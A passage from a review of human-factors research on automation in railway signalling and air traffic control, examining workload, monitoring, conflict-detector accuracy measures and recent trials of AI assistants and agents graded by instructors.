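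The test also wrongly assumes two independent groups, when the same six signallers produced both sets of scores. A test for paired scores would account for the correlation between the signallers' scores with ARS and their scores with auto-routes. With this ratio and six people, it would reach significance only if that correlation were stronger than about 0.6, whether positive or negative. The paper shows the individual scores only as bars on a chart, so the correlation is hard to determine.

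The difference in spread may well be real, since it is large and there is a good reason to expect it. But with six scores in each condition, one bad run could account for much of the spread with auto-routes. There may also have been no way to score much above the ARS average once the platform had closed, in which case scores near that limit would bunch together whatever the signallers did. These six signallers performed most consistently with ARS on these runs, but that is weak evidence about signallers in general.

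### The same machine in every run

Even if the difference in consistency is real, it is unclear whether it came from the people or the software. In the manual runs, six people each set about 254 routes in their own way. In the ARS runs, each of them set about 31, and the same software, working from the same timetable, set most of the rest, so the ARS scores partly measure the software's performance.

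Balfe and colleagues explain how ARS could help. An experienced signaller can handle Stratford, but has a lot to watch, and anyone can miss a train or deal with two in the wrong order. ARS keeps setting routes where the signaller is not looking, so a moment's inattention does less harm. Passengers benefit just as much whether the signaller or the software deserves the credit. However, more consistent performance does not mean that the signallers had become more alike in skill, or that they would have performed alike if ARS had stopped.

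To help separate the two, the researchers could have run ARS with nobody at the controls until the platform closed, or scored only the trains that the signaller routed by hand, but they did neither.

A low standard deviation can also hide a software error that affects every run equally. If a fault in ARS lowered all six scores by four points, the average would fall from 84.83 to 80.83, but the standard deviation would stay at 1.94. Signallers' errors widen the spread because six people are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same junction.

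Signallers who work with ARS know this sort of fault. Each workstation has its own version, with tables that set how much weight each factor gets when two trains conflict. Balfe found that the programmers could hardly get these weights right for every situation, and that corrections were expensive and needed extensive testing, so many oddities stayed in the system for years. One signaller said that when empty trains came out of Kidderminster early, ARS would run them into the station and delay trains that were on time.

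Errors in the timetable database have a similar effect. If a planner enters a wrong code, ARS can send a train the wrong way, whoever is on duty. The same error matters much less in a manually signalled area because the signaller notices and compensates.

People can learn to anticipate errors that recur. Signallers told Balfe that they knew the trouble spots and either watched them closely or blocked them in advance. This knowledge helps least when the errors are new, and several of the problems appeared just after a timetable change, before anyone at the workstation could learn them. The signallers in the experiment used a system and timetable that they worked with every day, so they may have prevented errors that a newcomer would have missed.

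### Watching ARS and holding it back

The researchers recorded active monitoring when signallers sat up to look at the screens, and passive monitoring when they sat back. In an average 15 minutes, the signallers spent 365 seconds monitoring passively with ARS, 236 with auto-routes and 21.5 with manual working. After the platform closed, passive monitoring with ARS dropped sharply, and active monitoring rose to about the same level as with the other two.

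Balfe and colleagues take this as a sign that signallers regulate their own workload, sitting up when they need to and relaxing otherwise. However, posture is only a rough indication of attention, since someone leaning back may be following every train or thinking about something else. In earlier observations at real workstations, Balfe often saw signallers intervene straight after a period of passive monitoring, so at least some of them had been paying attention.

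The signallers differed widely in how long they spent passively monitoring. The standard deviation was 273 seconds with ARS and 223 with auto-routes, nearly as large as the averages. These figures combine the periods before and after the platform closure, so some of the spread with ARS reflects the sharp drop when the platform closed. With auto-routes, passive monitoring hardly changed after the closure, so most of the spread must come from differences between people. One possible source of these differences is trust in the automation, which Balfe, Sharples and Wilson investigated in *Understanding is key* by observing signallers at work.

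Signallers varied a great deal in how they watched ARS, yet their scores were most consistent when they used it. The simplest explanation is that how closely they watched had little effect on the scores in a half-hour run with a mild disruption. That supports the idea that the consistent scores came largely from ARS. It also means the experiment was a poor test of whether relaxed monitoring is safe, since nothing happened that only an attentive signaller would have caught.

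Balfe used an eye-tracking camera, mounted on a bicycle helmet, to record where the signallers were looking. The helmet put some people off taking part, and only 11 of the 18 recordings were usable. The signallers spent about 36 percent of their viewing time on Bow with either kind of automation, and 30 percent with manual working. Bow is where trains from London approach Stratford and the signaller has to decide their order. The difference could easily be chance, because Balfe compared eight areas of the screen and found a significant difference only at Bow. If it is real, perhaps automation left the signallers freer to watch the place where the next decision would arise.

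The signallers' use of reminders shows most clearly how they worked with ARS. Reminders are mainly meant to protect staff working on the track and to remind the signaller that they are there. All three ways of working required some reminders to protect the closed platform, but in each ARS run the signallers used about 20 more to keep ARS from setting routes they did not want. ARS has an official switch for turning it off in one part of the area, but the signallers hardly used it. Balfe thought they might be unsure which tracks each switch covered.

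People often adapt tools in this way. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* found that staff in heart-surgery operating rooms changed both their newly installed computer equipment and their own tasks to get the work done. But if signallers use most of the reminders on a screen to manage traffic, the few that protect people on the track stand out less.

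Heavy use of reminders also makes it harder to judge how well ARS performed. The researchers had no measure of how often its decisions during the disruption were right, so the results cannot be compared with those of studies that set the automation's reliability at a known level. They could not have worked this out afterwards from the routes that ARS set, because a reminder blocks a route before ARS can set it. Some of the 27 reminders may have prevented a mistake, and others may have held up a train that ARS was about to route correctly.

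## When automation adds to the operator's workload

ARS lowered signallers' workload even during a disruption, although they had to spend time holding it back. But in a Dutch rail simulation and an American air traffic simulation, operators reported more work with the automation than without it. In a NASA study, automation lowered air traffic controllers' workload in sessions that started quiet, but made almost no difference in sessions that started busy.

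### Work removed, moved and added

Automation removes work when it takes over an operator's task, but it can also move work from one operator to another or add work that nobody had before. The added work is usually checking what the machine is doing, giving it information, or coordinating with colleagues. A dispatching assistant in Germany, for instance, led to extra phone calls.

With Automatic Route Setting (ARS), the signallers at Liverpool Street had far fewer routes to set but more reminders to place, and their work decreased overall. They could not pass work to a colleague, because each signaller worked alone.

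Researchers who study only one role in a real control room can conclude that automation has removed work when it has shifted that work to someone else. Collecting workload ratings from everyone helps, but ratings from different people cannot be added up. If a signaller's rating falls by one point and a colleague's rises by one, the team's total work may have increased or decreased. To find out, researchers would also have to record who does each task and how long it takes.

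Some of the added work decreases with practice, because an unfamiliar tool takes conscious effort to use. The Liverpool Street signallers worked with ARS every day, while the operators in the Dutch and American simulations had just learned to use the new equipment. Their inexperience could partly explain why the results differed.

### Self-driving trains in a Dutch simulation

*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of grade 2 automatic train operation (ATO), in which trains drive themselves between stations while a driver supervises from the cab. It was the first Dutch simulation with human operators to examine how such trains affect the people who control the traffic.

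The simulation took place at the Utrecht facilities of ProRail, which manages the Dutch rail network. It covered the busy line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, which passes through Schiphol Airport. A full team had two signallers, one driver and one network controller, who oversees several signallers' areas and reroutes, replans or cancels trains. Seven teams took part, with 13 signallers, six network controllers and seven drivers. A simulation expert filled in for anyone who was ill.

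Each team worked through two scenarios. In the delay scenario, several trains ran between 6 and 10 minutes late and held up others. In the disruption scenario, after ten normal minutes, a police operation kept a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed at Diemen Zuid. The teams worked both scenarios first with conventional trains and then, after lunch and a short training session, with every train driving itself.

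After each run, participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale. The table shows the average ratings, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| Scenario | Role | Conventional trains | Self-driving trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Signallers | 2.8 (13) | 3.6 (9) |
| Delay | Network controllers | 2.2 (5) | 3.3 (4) |
| Delay | Drivers | 3.3 (6) | 3.0 (3) |
| Disruption | Signallers | 3.6 (9) | 4.0 (13) |
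| Disruption | Network controllers | 3.5 (4) | 4.0 (6) |
| Disruption | Drivers | 3.0 (5) | 3.2 (6) |

Averaged over all three roles, the rating rose significantly in the delay scenario, from 2.8 to 3.4 (p = 0.02). It also rose in the disruption, from 3.4 to 3.8, but not significantly. Dressler and colleagues say they focus on signallers and network controllers because the drivers' ratings were fairly stable and earlier research had found that drivers of such trains have too little to do. The significant result is therefore best read as a finding about traffic control staff.

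Some ratings are missing, so the averages partly compare different people. Four of the 13 signallers who rated the delay scenario with conventional trains have no rating for it with self-driving trains. The researchers used a statistical model that accounts for how high or low each person usually rates, which reduces this problem but does not remove it if the people with missing ratings had an unusually easy or hard time.

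Even with self-driving trains, no group's average workload rating rose above 4, the middle of the scale. The signallers and network controllers had more work, but on average they were not close to overload.

### Why a late train took more work

The self-driving trains automated much of the driver's job, while the signallers' tools stayed almost the same. The trains sent new estimates of their arrival times to the traffic management system, the software staff use to adjust each train's plan. However, the version in the simulation did not detect conflicts or suggest solutions.

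Dutch signallers normally deal with a late train locally. If a train due at 10:00 is running six minutes late, the signaller changes when the system will set its route but leaves 10:00 in the plan, so passengers see the planned time and the delay. A self-driving train, however, takes its target from the planned time, so someone has to change the plan to give it a realistic target. In the simulation, the network controller had to do this.

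Some work therefore moved from signallers to network controllers. Both groups' ratings rose in the delay scenario, although the signallers' ratings should have fallen if nothing else had changed. Participants attributed the rise to how the system handled the trains' information, which they said required more actions. They also wanted more help with several types of planning conflict. Without it, anyone who changed one train's plan had to work out whether that train would now conflict with another.

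Operators raised a further mismatch in a debriefing. The trains drive to a plan in seconds, while Dutch traffic control works in minutes.

The simulation does not show how much each of these problems contributed. Dressler and colleagues do not report a count of the extra actions, and they did not analyse the phone logs or the recordings. They base their explanation mainly on what participants told them and what observers saw.

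It suggests a reason the rise was smaller during the disruption. When a train cannot leave Schiphol, staff have to reroute and replan trains whether or not the trains drive themselves, so the mismatch matters less. But with so few participants, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the extra work had disappeared.

### What the order of the runs does to the result

The runs with self-driving trains always came second, and participants said these runs were easier because they already knew the scenarios. Signallers gave this an average score of 4.2 out of 5. Familiarity should have lowered their workload ratings, so it may have hidden part of the increase in workload.

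Tiredness or inexperience with the new functions could also have raised the afternoon ratings. Participants had only just learned the functions, although signallers and network controllers said they got used to the new screens quickly. Only five of the 13 signallers and none of the network controllers knew the area, but this probably explains little of the increase, because the area was at least as unfamiliar in the morning.

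The researchers planned to measure task performance but left it out of the analysis because technical problems sometimes forced them to pause or interrupt a run. It is therefore unknown whether the extra work made the trains more punctual.

Trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5, a significant drop (p = 0.045). A follow-up, *Best practices report from mainline capacity assessment* (Aoun, Sehic and colleagues, 2026), gives the same result as a fall from 17.5 to 15.9 out of 25. Participants answered the trust questions before the first run and after the last, so the drop may partly reflect the faults in the simulator. Signallers and network controllers saw some benefits, such as more accurate arrival times, but judged the current system unacceptable for operational use.

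Practice would not resolve the mismatch over late trains. Dressler and colleagues propose either developing the traffic management system to fit the current Dutch roles or redefining the roles to fit the system. They also warn against basing a business case on results from such an early prototype.

A more complete system might remove some of the work that the prototype added. Aoun and colleagues describe a separate technical demonstration in which software checked for trains that would need the same stretch of track at the same time. In one case, the software gave the train behind an extra intermediate target time, which slowed it and avoided the conflict without anyone changing the plan. When the software could not solve a conflict, it alerted the operators. This conflict-handling function was inactive in the simulation that measured workload.

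Aoun and colleagues add that such software could create extra work if it updates its advice too often. They recommend checking that the trains' information does not cause a net increase in manual actions for signallers and network controllers.

### A planning tool that competed for the assistant's attention

In the American simulation, controllers worked in pairs. The radar controller spoke to the pilots and kept aircraft apart. The data controller helped by watching the same radar display, phoning neighbouring sectors and arranging for aircraft to pass from one sector to another. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested what happened when the FAA gave the data controller a tool that looked for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead.

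The 16 participants were working controllers with an average of 15 years' experience, and each was to work in both roles. There were three levels of automation:

- **None:** paper flight strips.
- **Limited:** electronic strips that showed which aircraft had a predicted conflict.
- **Full:** the same strips, a map of the conflicts, and trial planning, which let the controller enter a new height, speed or route and see whether it would solve the problem.

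The controllers worked with light traffic, averaging about 25 aircraft, and heavy traffic, averaging about 35. None had trained on the tool before. They had two days of classroom teaching and one day of hands-on practice with it.

Willems and Heiney state in their abstract that more automation raised workload and lowered situation awareness, but their detailed results are weaker. Because they tested many measures, they often set a stricter significance threshold to avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones. When they tested two measures together, for example, each had to reach p < 0.025 instead of p < 0.05. They called a difference that met only the usual 0.05 threshold a trend.

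| Measure | Result | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Average workload during the run | Rose with automation | Trend |
| Highest workload during the run | Higher with full than limited automation | Significant |
| How hard controllers said they had worked | Higher with full automation than none | Significant |
| Time pressure, from NASA-TLX | Higher with full automation | Trend |
| Correct answers about the whole sector | Fell as automation increased | Trend |
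| Speed of answers about the current position of two aircraft | Faster with full than limited automation | Trend |

When asked after each run, controllers reported working significantly harder with the full tool than with paper strips, but no other workload measure differed significantly between the two. Peak workload was higher with the full tool than with the limited one, but neither differed significantly from paper. Situation awareness results were mixed, and in some tests controllers did worse with the limited tool than with either paper or the full tool. Willems and Heiney suggest that the limited tool took away the paper strips, which controllers had learned to use to build a picture of the traffic, without providing a map to replace them.

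Missing data make the results harder to interpret. The first ten controllers did not work under every condition, and only six controllers had complete data. The researchers filled the gaps with the overall average. This tends to bring the averages for the conditions closer together, which can hide real differences. It also makes the data look less variable than they were, which can make chance differences look significant.

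The cause of the extra work is clearer than its size. With more automation, data controllers looked less at the radar display and more at the tool, so they were less available to help their partners, the radar controllers. When radar controllers needed immediate help in heavy traffic, the researchers saw data controllers stop using the tool and return to their old duties. The controllers also trusted the tool least in heavy traffic, although its calculations were the same.

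The tool thus gave data controllers a new job, planning well ahead, without taking away the old one. Willems and Heiney conclude that the tool will probably go unused in heavy traffic unless the roles of the data and radar controllers change. A study that measured only the person using the tool could easily miss any loss of help for the radar controller.

Planning ahead also seems to have required more coordination. With the full tool, controllers spent considerably longer talking to controllers in the next sector when traffic was light than when it was heavy. Willems and Heiney think light traffic gave them time to work out detailed plans and discuss them. The tool could normally share proposed plans between sectors, but the version in the experiment lacked that function.

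An air traffic expert also rated the controllers' work. Where the ratings differed between levels of automation, they were higher for the more automated conditions, but the controllers themselves tended to feel they performed worse with the full tool in heavy traffic. They may have disagreed partly because the expert mostly watched the radar controller, while the data controller, whose role changed most, had to deal with the tool. The expert's ratings are some evidence that the automation helped, but they come from one person with a limited view of the data controller's work.

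### Busy and quiet periods in a different order

The Dutch and American studies compared whole runs, but a controller's workload changes during a session as traffic rises and falls, and the benefit of automation may depend on the workload that came before. Edwards, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *The relationship between workload and performance in air traffic control*, tested this at NASA with eight retired controllers who averaged nearly 27 years' experience.

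The controllers handled a simulated sector with traffic descending towards Phoenix. Each 90-minute run had three steady 20-minute periods, with gradual changes between them. Traffic went from busy to quiet and back to busy in half the runs, and from quiet to busy and back to quiet in the rest. The busy periods had matching numbers of aircraft in both orders, and so did the quiet periods.

In the manual condition, controllers found and solved conflicts and had to deliver arriving aircraft to a set point within 30 seconds of their scheduled times. In the automated condition, software dealt with the conflicts while the controllers managed the arrivals. They also monitored the software and could step in if they thought it would fail to keep aircraft apart. Routine jobs such as handing aircraft to the next sector were automatic in both conditions. The researchers expected the automation to reduce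 workload and make arrivals more punctual.

Controllers rated their workload from 1 to 6 every three minutes. The table shows the averages for the steady periods.

| Order of traffic | Condition | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, quiet, busy | Manual | 3.67 | 2.87 | 3.85 |
| Busy, quiet, busy | Automated | 3.48 | 2.85 | 3.98 |
| Quiet, busy, quiet | Manual | 2.78 | 4.06 | 3.33 |
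| Quiet, busy, quiet | Automated | 2.59 | 3.60 | 3.01 |

When the run started quiet, workload was lower with automation in all three periods, by as much as 0.46 points. When it started busy, automation made little difference, and workload was rated slightly higher with it in the last period. Edwards and colleagues tested how workload changed from one period to the next but did not directly test the difference between manual and automated work. The study included only eight controllers, so the apparent effect of automation needs to be checked in a larger study.

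The evidence for an effect of earlier traffic is stronger. In the manual runs that started quiet, controllers rated the first quiet period at 2.78 and the last at 3.33, a significant difference (p < 0.05), even though the amount of traffic was the same. With automation the ratings were 2.59 and 3.01, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061). The researchers do not think controllers were still clearing up earlier delays, because they had time to do so during the ten-minute changeover.

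They suggest that a quiet spell between two busy ones lets controllers recover and prepare, whereas a quiet start may leave them less alert, so the next busy period feels harder and automation can reduce their workload more. They also suggest that the slightly higher rating in the final busy period with automation may reflect the extra effort controllers needed to build a picture of the growing traffic when they had not been solving conflicts. These explanations fit the ratings, but the experiment did not test them.

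Researchers who tested this software with only one order of traffic could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Having it take over conflicts would have appeared to save controllers almost no work if every run had started busy, but a useful amount if every run had started quiet.

The automation had little effect on average punctuality. Controllers delivered about nine in ten arrivals successfully in both conditions, with an average error of 11.9 seconds in manual runs and 10.7 seconds in automated ones. However, delays varied more towards the end of the manual runs. In the last part of the runs that ended busy, the standard deviation was 21.4 seconds with manual control and less than 14 seconds with automation. Automation may therefore have helped controllers perform steadily late in a session, even when they did not report less work.

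Arrivals also tended to run late, with or without automation, around the times when the researchers had planned conflicts between aircraft. Edwards and colleagues suggest that controllers let arrival times slip while they made sure those conflicts did not happen, even when the software was responsible for preventing them. If so, controllers were still doing the work of checking that the software had solved the conflicts.

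## How far decision support improves accuracy

How closely a controller needs to check the software depends on how often it is wrong and in what way. A conflict detector can miss a real conflict, or it can alert the controller to two aircraft that would have passed safely. Designers can usually reduce the misses by accepting more false alerts. Safety depends on how many conflicts both the tool and the controller miss, and that number depends as much on how the controller uses the tool as on the tool itself.

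### Hits, misses and false alarms

A detector can produce four results when it examines a pair of aircraft. An alert is a hit if the aircraft are in conflict and a false alarm if they are not. If there is no alert, the result is a miss when the aircraft are in conflict and a correct rejection when they are not.

Suppose a tool examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 20 are in conflict. It detects 95 percent of the conflicts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980 pairs.

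| | In conflict | Not in conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 19 hits | 49 false alarms | 68 |
| No alert | 1 miss | 931 correct rejections | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

These counts give four common measures of accuracy.

| Measure | Calculation | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Hits ÷ all real conflicts | 19 ÷ 20 = 95% |
| False-alarm rate | False alarms ÷ all pairs not in conflict | 49 ÷ 980 = 5% |
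| Share of alerts that are real | Hits ÷ all alerts | 19 ÷ 68 = 28% |
| Reliability | Hits and correct rejections ÷ all pairs | 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95% |

An engineer could truthfully call this tool 95 percent reliable even though nearly three in four of the alerts a controller sees are false. Conflicts are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than there are conflicts. In quieter airspace, with only 5 conflicts per 1,000 pairs, about 9 percent of the tool's alerts would be correct.

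Reliability alone can be misleading. A tool that never gave an alert would be right about 980 of the 1,000 pairs, or 98 percent, but it would be useless because it would miss every conflict. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists 70 percent accuracy for a machine-learning conflict detector from an earlier European project. Without separate figures for misses and false alarms, readers cannot tell whether the detector would help a controller.

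### What the controller adds

Suppose a controller working by hand finds 90 percent of conflicts, and so misses two of the 20. With the tool, the controller could still examine every pair and also respond to the alerts. A conflict would then get through only if both missed it. If their errors are unrelated, that happens for 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of conflicts, or one in 200.

A controller who examines only the 68 flagged pairs will miss the conflict that the tool missed. The joint miss rate is then at least 5 percent, ten times as high. It stays at 5 percent only if the controller recognises all 19 real conflicts among the 49 false alarms. If the controller wrongly dismissed one real alert in ten, the controller and tool together would catch 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent of conflicts, fewer than the controller would have caught alone.

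| Way of working | Conflicts missed |
|---|---|
| Controller without the tool | 10% |
| Controller examines every pair and also uses the alerts | 0.5% |
| Controller examines only flagged pairs and recognises every real conflict | 5% |
| Controller examines only flagged pairs and dismisses one real alert in ten | 14.5% |

The 0.5 percent figure is optimistic because the same conflicts may be hard for both the tool and the controller to detect. For instance, both could mispredict the path of an aircraft that climbs more slowly than usual. If the controller overlooked every conflict that the tool missed, the joint miss rate would be 5 percent.

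If operators examine every pair, the detector also saves them no work. Much of the time it could save comes from skipping the pairs it has not flagged, and its misses are among those pairs. A tool can therefore lower workload and improve average accuracy while making its misses harder to catch.

### Experienced controllers with reliable and unreliable aids

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a decision aid that warned controllers of conflicts between aircraft. In two experiments, experienced, fully qualified controllers worked in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which pilots would choose more of their own routes and share decisions with controllers. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. When it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting one particular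 conflict without it.

Despite the second result, controllers with an imperfect aid did not necessarily do worse overall. In the worked example, a controller who examines only flagged pairs can find 19 of the 20 conflicts, compared with 18 by hand, but has no chance of finding the one the aid misses, which the same controller would have found nine times out of ten by hand. The average over all 20 conflicts would improve slightly even though performance on the missed conflict would be much worse. Metzger and Parasuraman's result shows why an experiment needs to measure accuracy on the conflicts the aid misses as well as overall accuracy, since an average can hide this harm.

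Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, examined whether the type of automation error affects controllers' performance. Some aircraft in their simulation chose their own paths, and the controllers were not responsible for them. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than without automation. With imperfect automation, their performance fell significantly and they felt more confident that they could manage without it. They tended to do worse with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, but the difference was marginal.

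The researchers also tracked the controllers' eyes to see whether imperfect automation drew attention away from the aircraft that were flying freely. They found no difference in how controllers looked at those aircraft or in how much they said they trusted the automation, so neither measure explains the drop in performance.

### How accurate a detector has to be

By 2012 the FAA was considering whether to show its Conflict Probe's alerts to radar controllers. The probe predicts losses of separation up to 20 minutes ahead, but its alerts appeared only on the data controller's display, and controllers generally thought too many were false. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues tried in *Separation Management* (2012) to find the minimum accuracy at which such a tool helps, and then to compare the probe's accuracy with that minimum.

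They combined 34 comparisons from 12 experiments in which people did a task with an imperfect aid and without one. For each comparison, they divided the difference between the two average scores by the standard deviation. A result of 0 means that the aid made no difference, and 0.5 is a moderate benefit. They then fitted a line to predict the benefit from the aid's reliability:

benefit = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

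The line crosses zero at a reliability of 0.65, so an aid that is right less than 65 percent of the time would tend to do more harm than good. This threshold is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 72 percent. Only two of the 12 experiments found any harm, and the threshold could not be calculated without them. The same research group ran both, using similar tasks.

The threshold is also a poor guide for air traffic control, because most of the participants were not experts in the task. Novices can gain a lot from a mediocre aid, but experienced controllers already find most conflicts by themselves. Rein and colleagues think that even an aid that is 80 or 90 percent reliable might worsen their performance.

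By their classification, only one of the experiments involved air traffic control. It comes from *Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management* (2010), also by Rovira and Parasuraman, and tested certified controllers. One of its aids missed a third of the conflicts but gave no false alarms, and controllers did about as well with it as by hand (a benefit of 0.07). Another flagged every conflict, but a quarter of its alerts were false. Controllers did significantly better with that aid than by hand (0.49).

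These results seem to contradict the 2007 finding that imperfect automation significantly degraded performance. Both can be true if the 2007 drop was relative to reliable automation, since controllers could do worse with an imperfect aid than with a perfect one but no worse than with none. An overall score could also hide poor detection of the conflicts that the aid missed, as in the worked example.

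### Scoring a real conflict detector

Rein and colleagues then calculated the Conflict Probe's accuracy from tests that FAA engineers ran on recorded flights over Washington and Chicago. Controllers had resolved nearly all the conflicts in the real traffic, so the engineers changed the times of the Washington flights to create enough new ones. They counted alerts that came too late as misses, because the probe rarely missed a conflict completely.

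| Measure | Washington, before changes | Washington, best result | Chicago, before changes | Chicago, after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 91.6% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 98.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 8.2% | 3.5% | 12.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of alerts that are real | 10.5% | 19.8% | 12.0% | 24.5% |
| Reliability, with correct rejections | 91.8% | 96.4% | 87.6% | 94.8% |
| Reliability, without correct rejections | 10.4% | 19.2% | 11.9% | 24.4% |

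The software changes roughly doubled the share of alerts that were real. At Washington, false alarms fell from about nine for every real conflict to about four. At Chicago, part of the improvement came from excluding aircraft that had strayed well off their routes, whose alerts would mostly have been false.

The probe's reliability at Washington is 96 percent if correct rejections are counted and 19 percent if they are not, so it passes the 65 percent threshold only when they are included. The engineers had included every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically of each other. Two aircraft 24 miles apart horizontally and 3,000 feet apart vertically would not worry any controller, yet if the probe gives no alert for them, that counts as a correct rejection.

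In the worked example, the false-alarm rate and reliability depend heavily on which pairs are counted. Suppose half of the 980 pairs that were not in conflict were so far apart that nobody would have checked them, and the tool correctly rejected them all. Leaving them out of the calculation raises the false-alarm rate from 5 to 10 percent and lowers reliability from 95 to 90 percent, although the tool has not changed. The share of alerts that are real stays at 28 percent because it does not depend on correct rejections.

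One advantage of reporting the share of alerts that are real is that controllers can easily understand it. But this share depends on how common conflicts are, so a figure from traffic that engineers have shifted in time may not hold in live traffic. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how much an aid helped people and either this share or the hit rate.

A false alarm may still be useful. Two aircraft due to pass 6 miles apart are not in conflict under a 5-mile minimum, but many controllers would want to watch them. The FAA engineers also tried a scoring method that counted such a pair as partly a conflict. At Washington, this raised the best share of alerts counted as real from 20 to 35 percent.

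### False alerts on the radar controller's screen

Four years later, FAA researchers tested the probe with eight controllers, who worked 12 sessions each (Bastholm, Fincannon and colleagues, 2016, *Evaluations of Conflict Probe Alert Reliability Requirements*). The alerts appeared either on the assistant's display only or on the radar controller's as well. Technical problems kept some alert settings from changing as planned, so the controllers worked with low alert reliability more often than the researchers intended.

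The controllers used the probe only when it was on the radar controller's display, where it improved their performance despite the unreliable alerts. They were less happy with the yellow alerts, which appear when the safety margins around two aircraft's predicted paths overlap. The older version of the software produced so many of these that controllers found them a nuisance and a distraction. The researchers recommend showing radar controllers only red alerts, which appear when the software predicts that the aircraft themselves will come too close, though controllers still wanted some information about near-conflicts.

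This is encouraging for detectors with many false alarms. However, the technical fault kept the settings from varying as planned, so the results cannot show how reliable the alerts must be before they help, which was the experiment's main question.

Together with Rovira and Parasuraman's results, the trial suggests that controllers cope better with false alarms than with misses. A false alarm takes up their time but leaves the aircraft visible for them to judge. However, the evidence is thin, and an experiment with students suggests the opposite. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, whose results Rein and colleagues include, had students fly a simulated aircraft with an aid that was right 60 percent of the time. When all the aid's errors were false alarms, the students did more than two standard deviations worse on a secondary task than without the aid, but when all its errors were misses, there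 was no significant difference. Frequent false alarms may do more harm to someone who has to break off from another task to check them than to a controller, whose main task already includes looking for conflicts.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

The early experiments are 10 to 20 years old, and newer tools do more than detection. Several recent European trials used experienced controllers, but their published results cover workload and traffic more than accuracy.

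The trial with the most useful design took place in March 2025 at ENAC, France's national civil aviation university. It was part of JARVIS, a project in SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme. Controllers used a conflict detector alone, the detector with advice from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions, or the detector with advice based on expert judgement (ENAC, 2025). Because all three setups used the same detector, the comparison could show what the advice adds and whether training on controllers' decisions improves it.

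All eight controllers in SESAR's JARVIS trial of AI for conflict resolution were licensed for en-route radar control and had more than ten years' experience. SESAR said after the trial that it was too early to give results, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*.

Another SESAR project, CODA, tested a system that hands flights over to an AI assistant when it predicts that the controller will need help. The system bases this prediction on the traffic, the controller's tasks and brain activity measured with sensors on the head. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports a simulation in Madrid with four controllers. The controller had to approve each handover at the lower level of automation, while at the higher level the system assigned flights itself and the controller could take them back.

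With an AI assistant managing some of the aircraft, the four controllers had measurably fewer conflicts at peak traffic, but no significant change in mental workload. Bonelli attributes the lack of change to the controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. Bonelli does not say how large the reduction in conflicts was, and with so few controllers it may not be reliable. It also doesn't show that the controllers detected conflicts better, because the assistant might have prevented conflicts among its own flights without helping them notice the rest.

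ASTRA, also a SESAR project, works further ahead, predicting up to an hour in advance where traffic will become too complex and recommending changes of height, speed or direction to prevent it. *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* (Gauci, Koopman and colleagues, 2026) tested it in simulations with controllers, their supervisors and the staff who manage traffic flow. Its recommendations reduced controllers' workload and increased capacity and safety, though participants wanted more realistic scenarios. A detector's hit rate would not measure this benefit, because ASTRA is meant to keep difficult situations from arising.

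Conflict detection depends on how accurately software predicts aircraft positions. Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, describe a detector that looks 15 minutes ahead. It is part of a larger AI assistant but uses ordinary calculations instead of AI. They explain that poorer predictions lead to more false and missed alerts and reduce how far ahead the detector can usefully look. They leave the acceptable error rates to future work.

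Their design handles near-conflicts more sensibly than a simple alert. It labels a pair of aircraft a conflict if they will pass within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other, and a "situation of interest" if they will pass within 10 nautical miles and 1,000 feet. It would therefore correctly label two aircraft passing 6 miles apart a situation of interest instead of giving a false conflict alert.

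The tool's suggestions also allow for the time people take to act. For each solution, it calculates the aircraft's path if the turn or height change begins at once, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and labels it conflict-free only if all three paths are clear. After 30 seconds the advice expires and the tool calculates again, which should keep a controller who responds slowly from carrying out a solution that no longer works.

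### Instructors grade two AI agents

Carvell and colleagues judged machine decisions by the standards that controllers apply to each other, which none of the trials above did. They put two prototype AI agents through their adapted version of NATS's basic course. The agents controlled the traffic themselves, so the grades measure the quality of the agents' decisions before any controller has checked them.

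One agent, Hawk, follows a decision tree of rules, which its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training materials. The other, Falcon, plans a path for each aircraft as a series of points and heights, then repeatedly adjusts the paths in search of a safe and efficient combination. Both could practise on the course's training exercises but, like human trainees, had no advance access to the test exercises.

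Each agent controlled three 30-minute test exercises. An instructor watched each exercise and wrote a report grading every area of competence on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor used all the reports to decide whether each area was satisfactory. The test did not cover communication or personal qualities because the agents sent instructions through software and did not speak to pilots.

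| Agent and test date | Safety | Coordination | Planning | Controlling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

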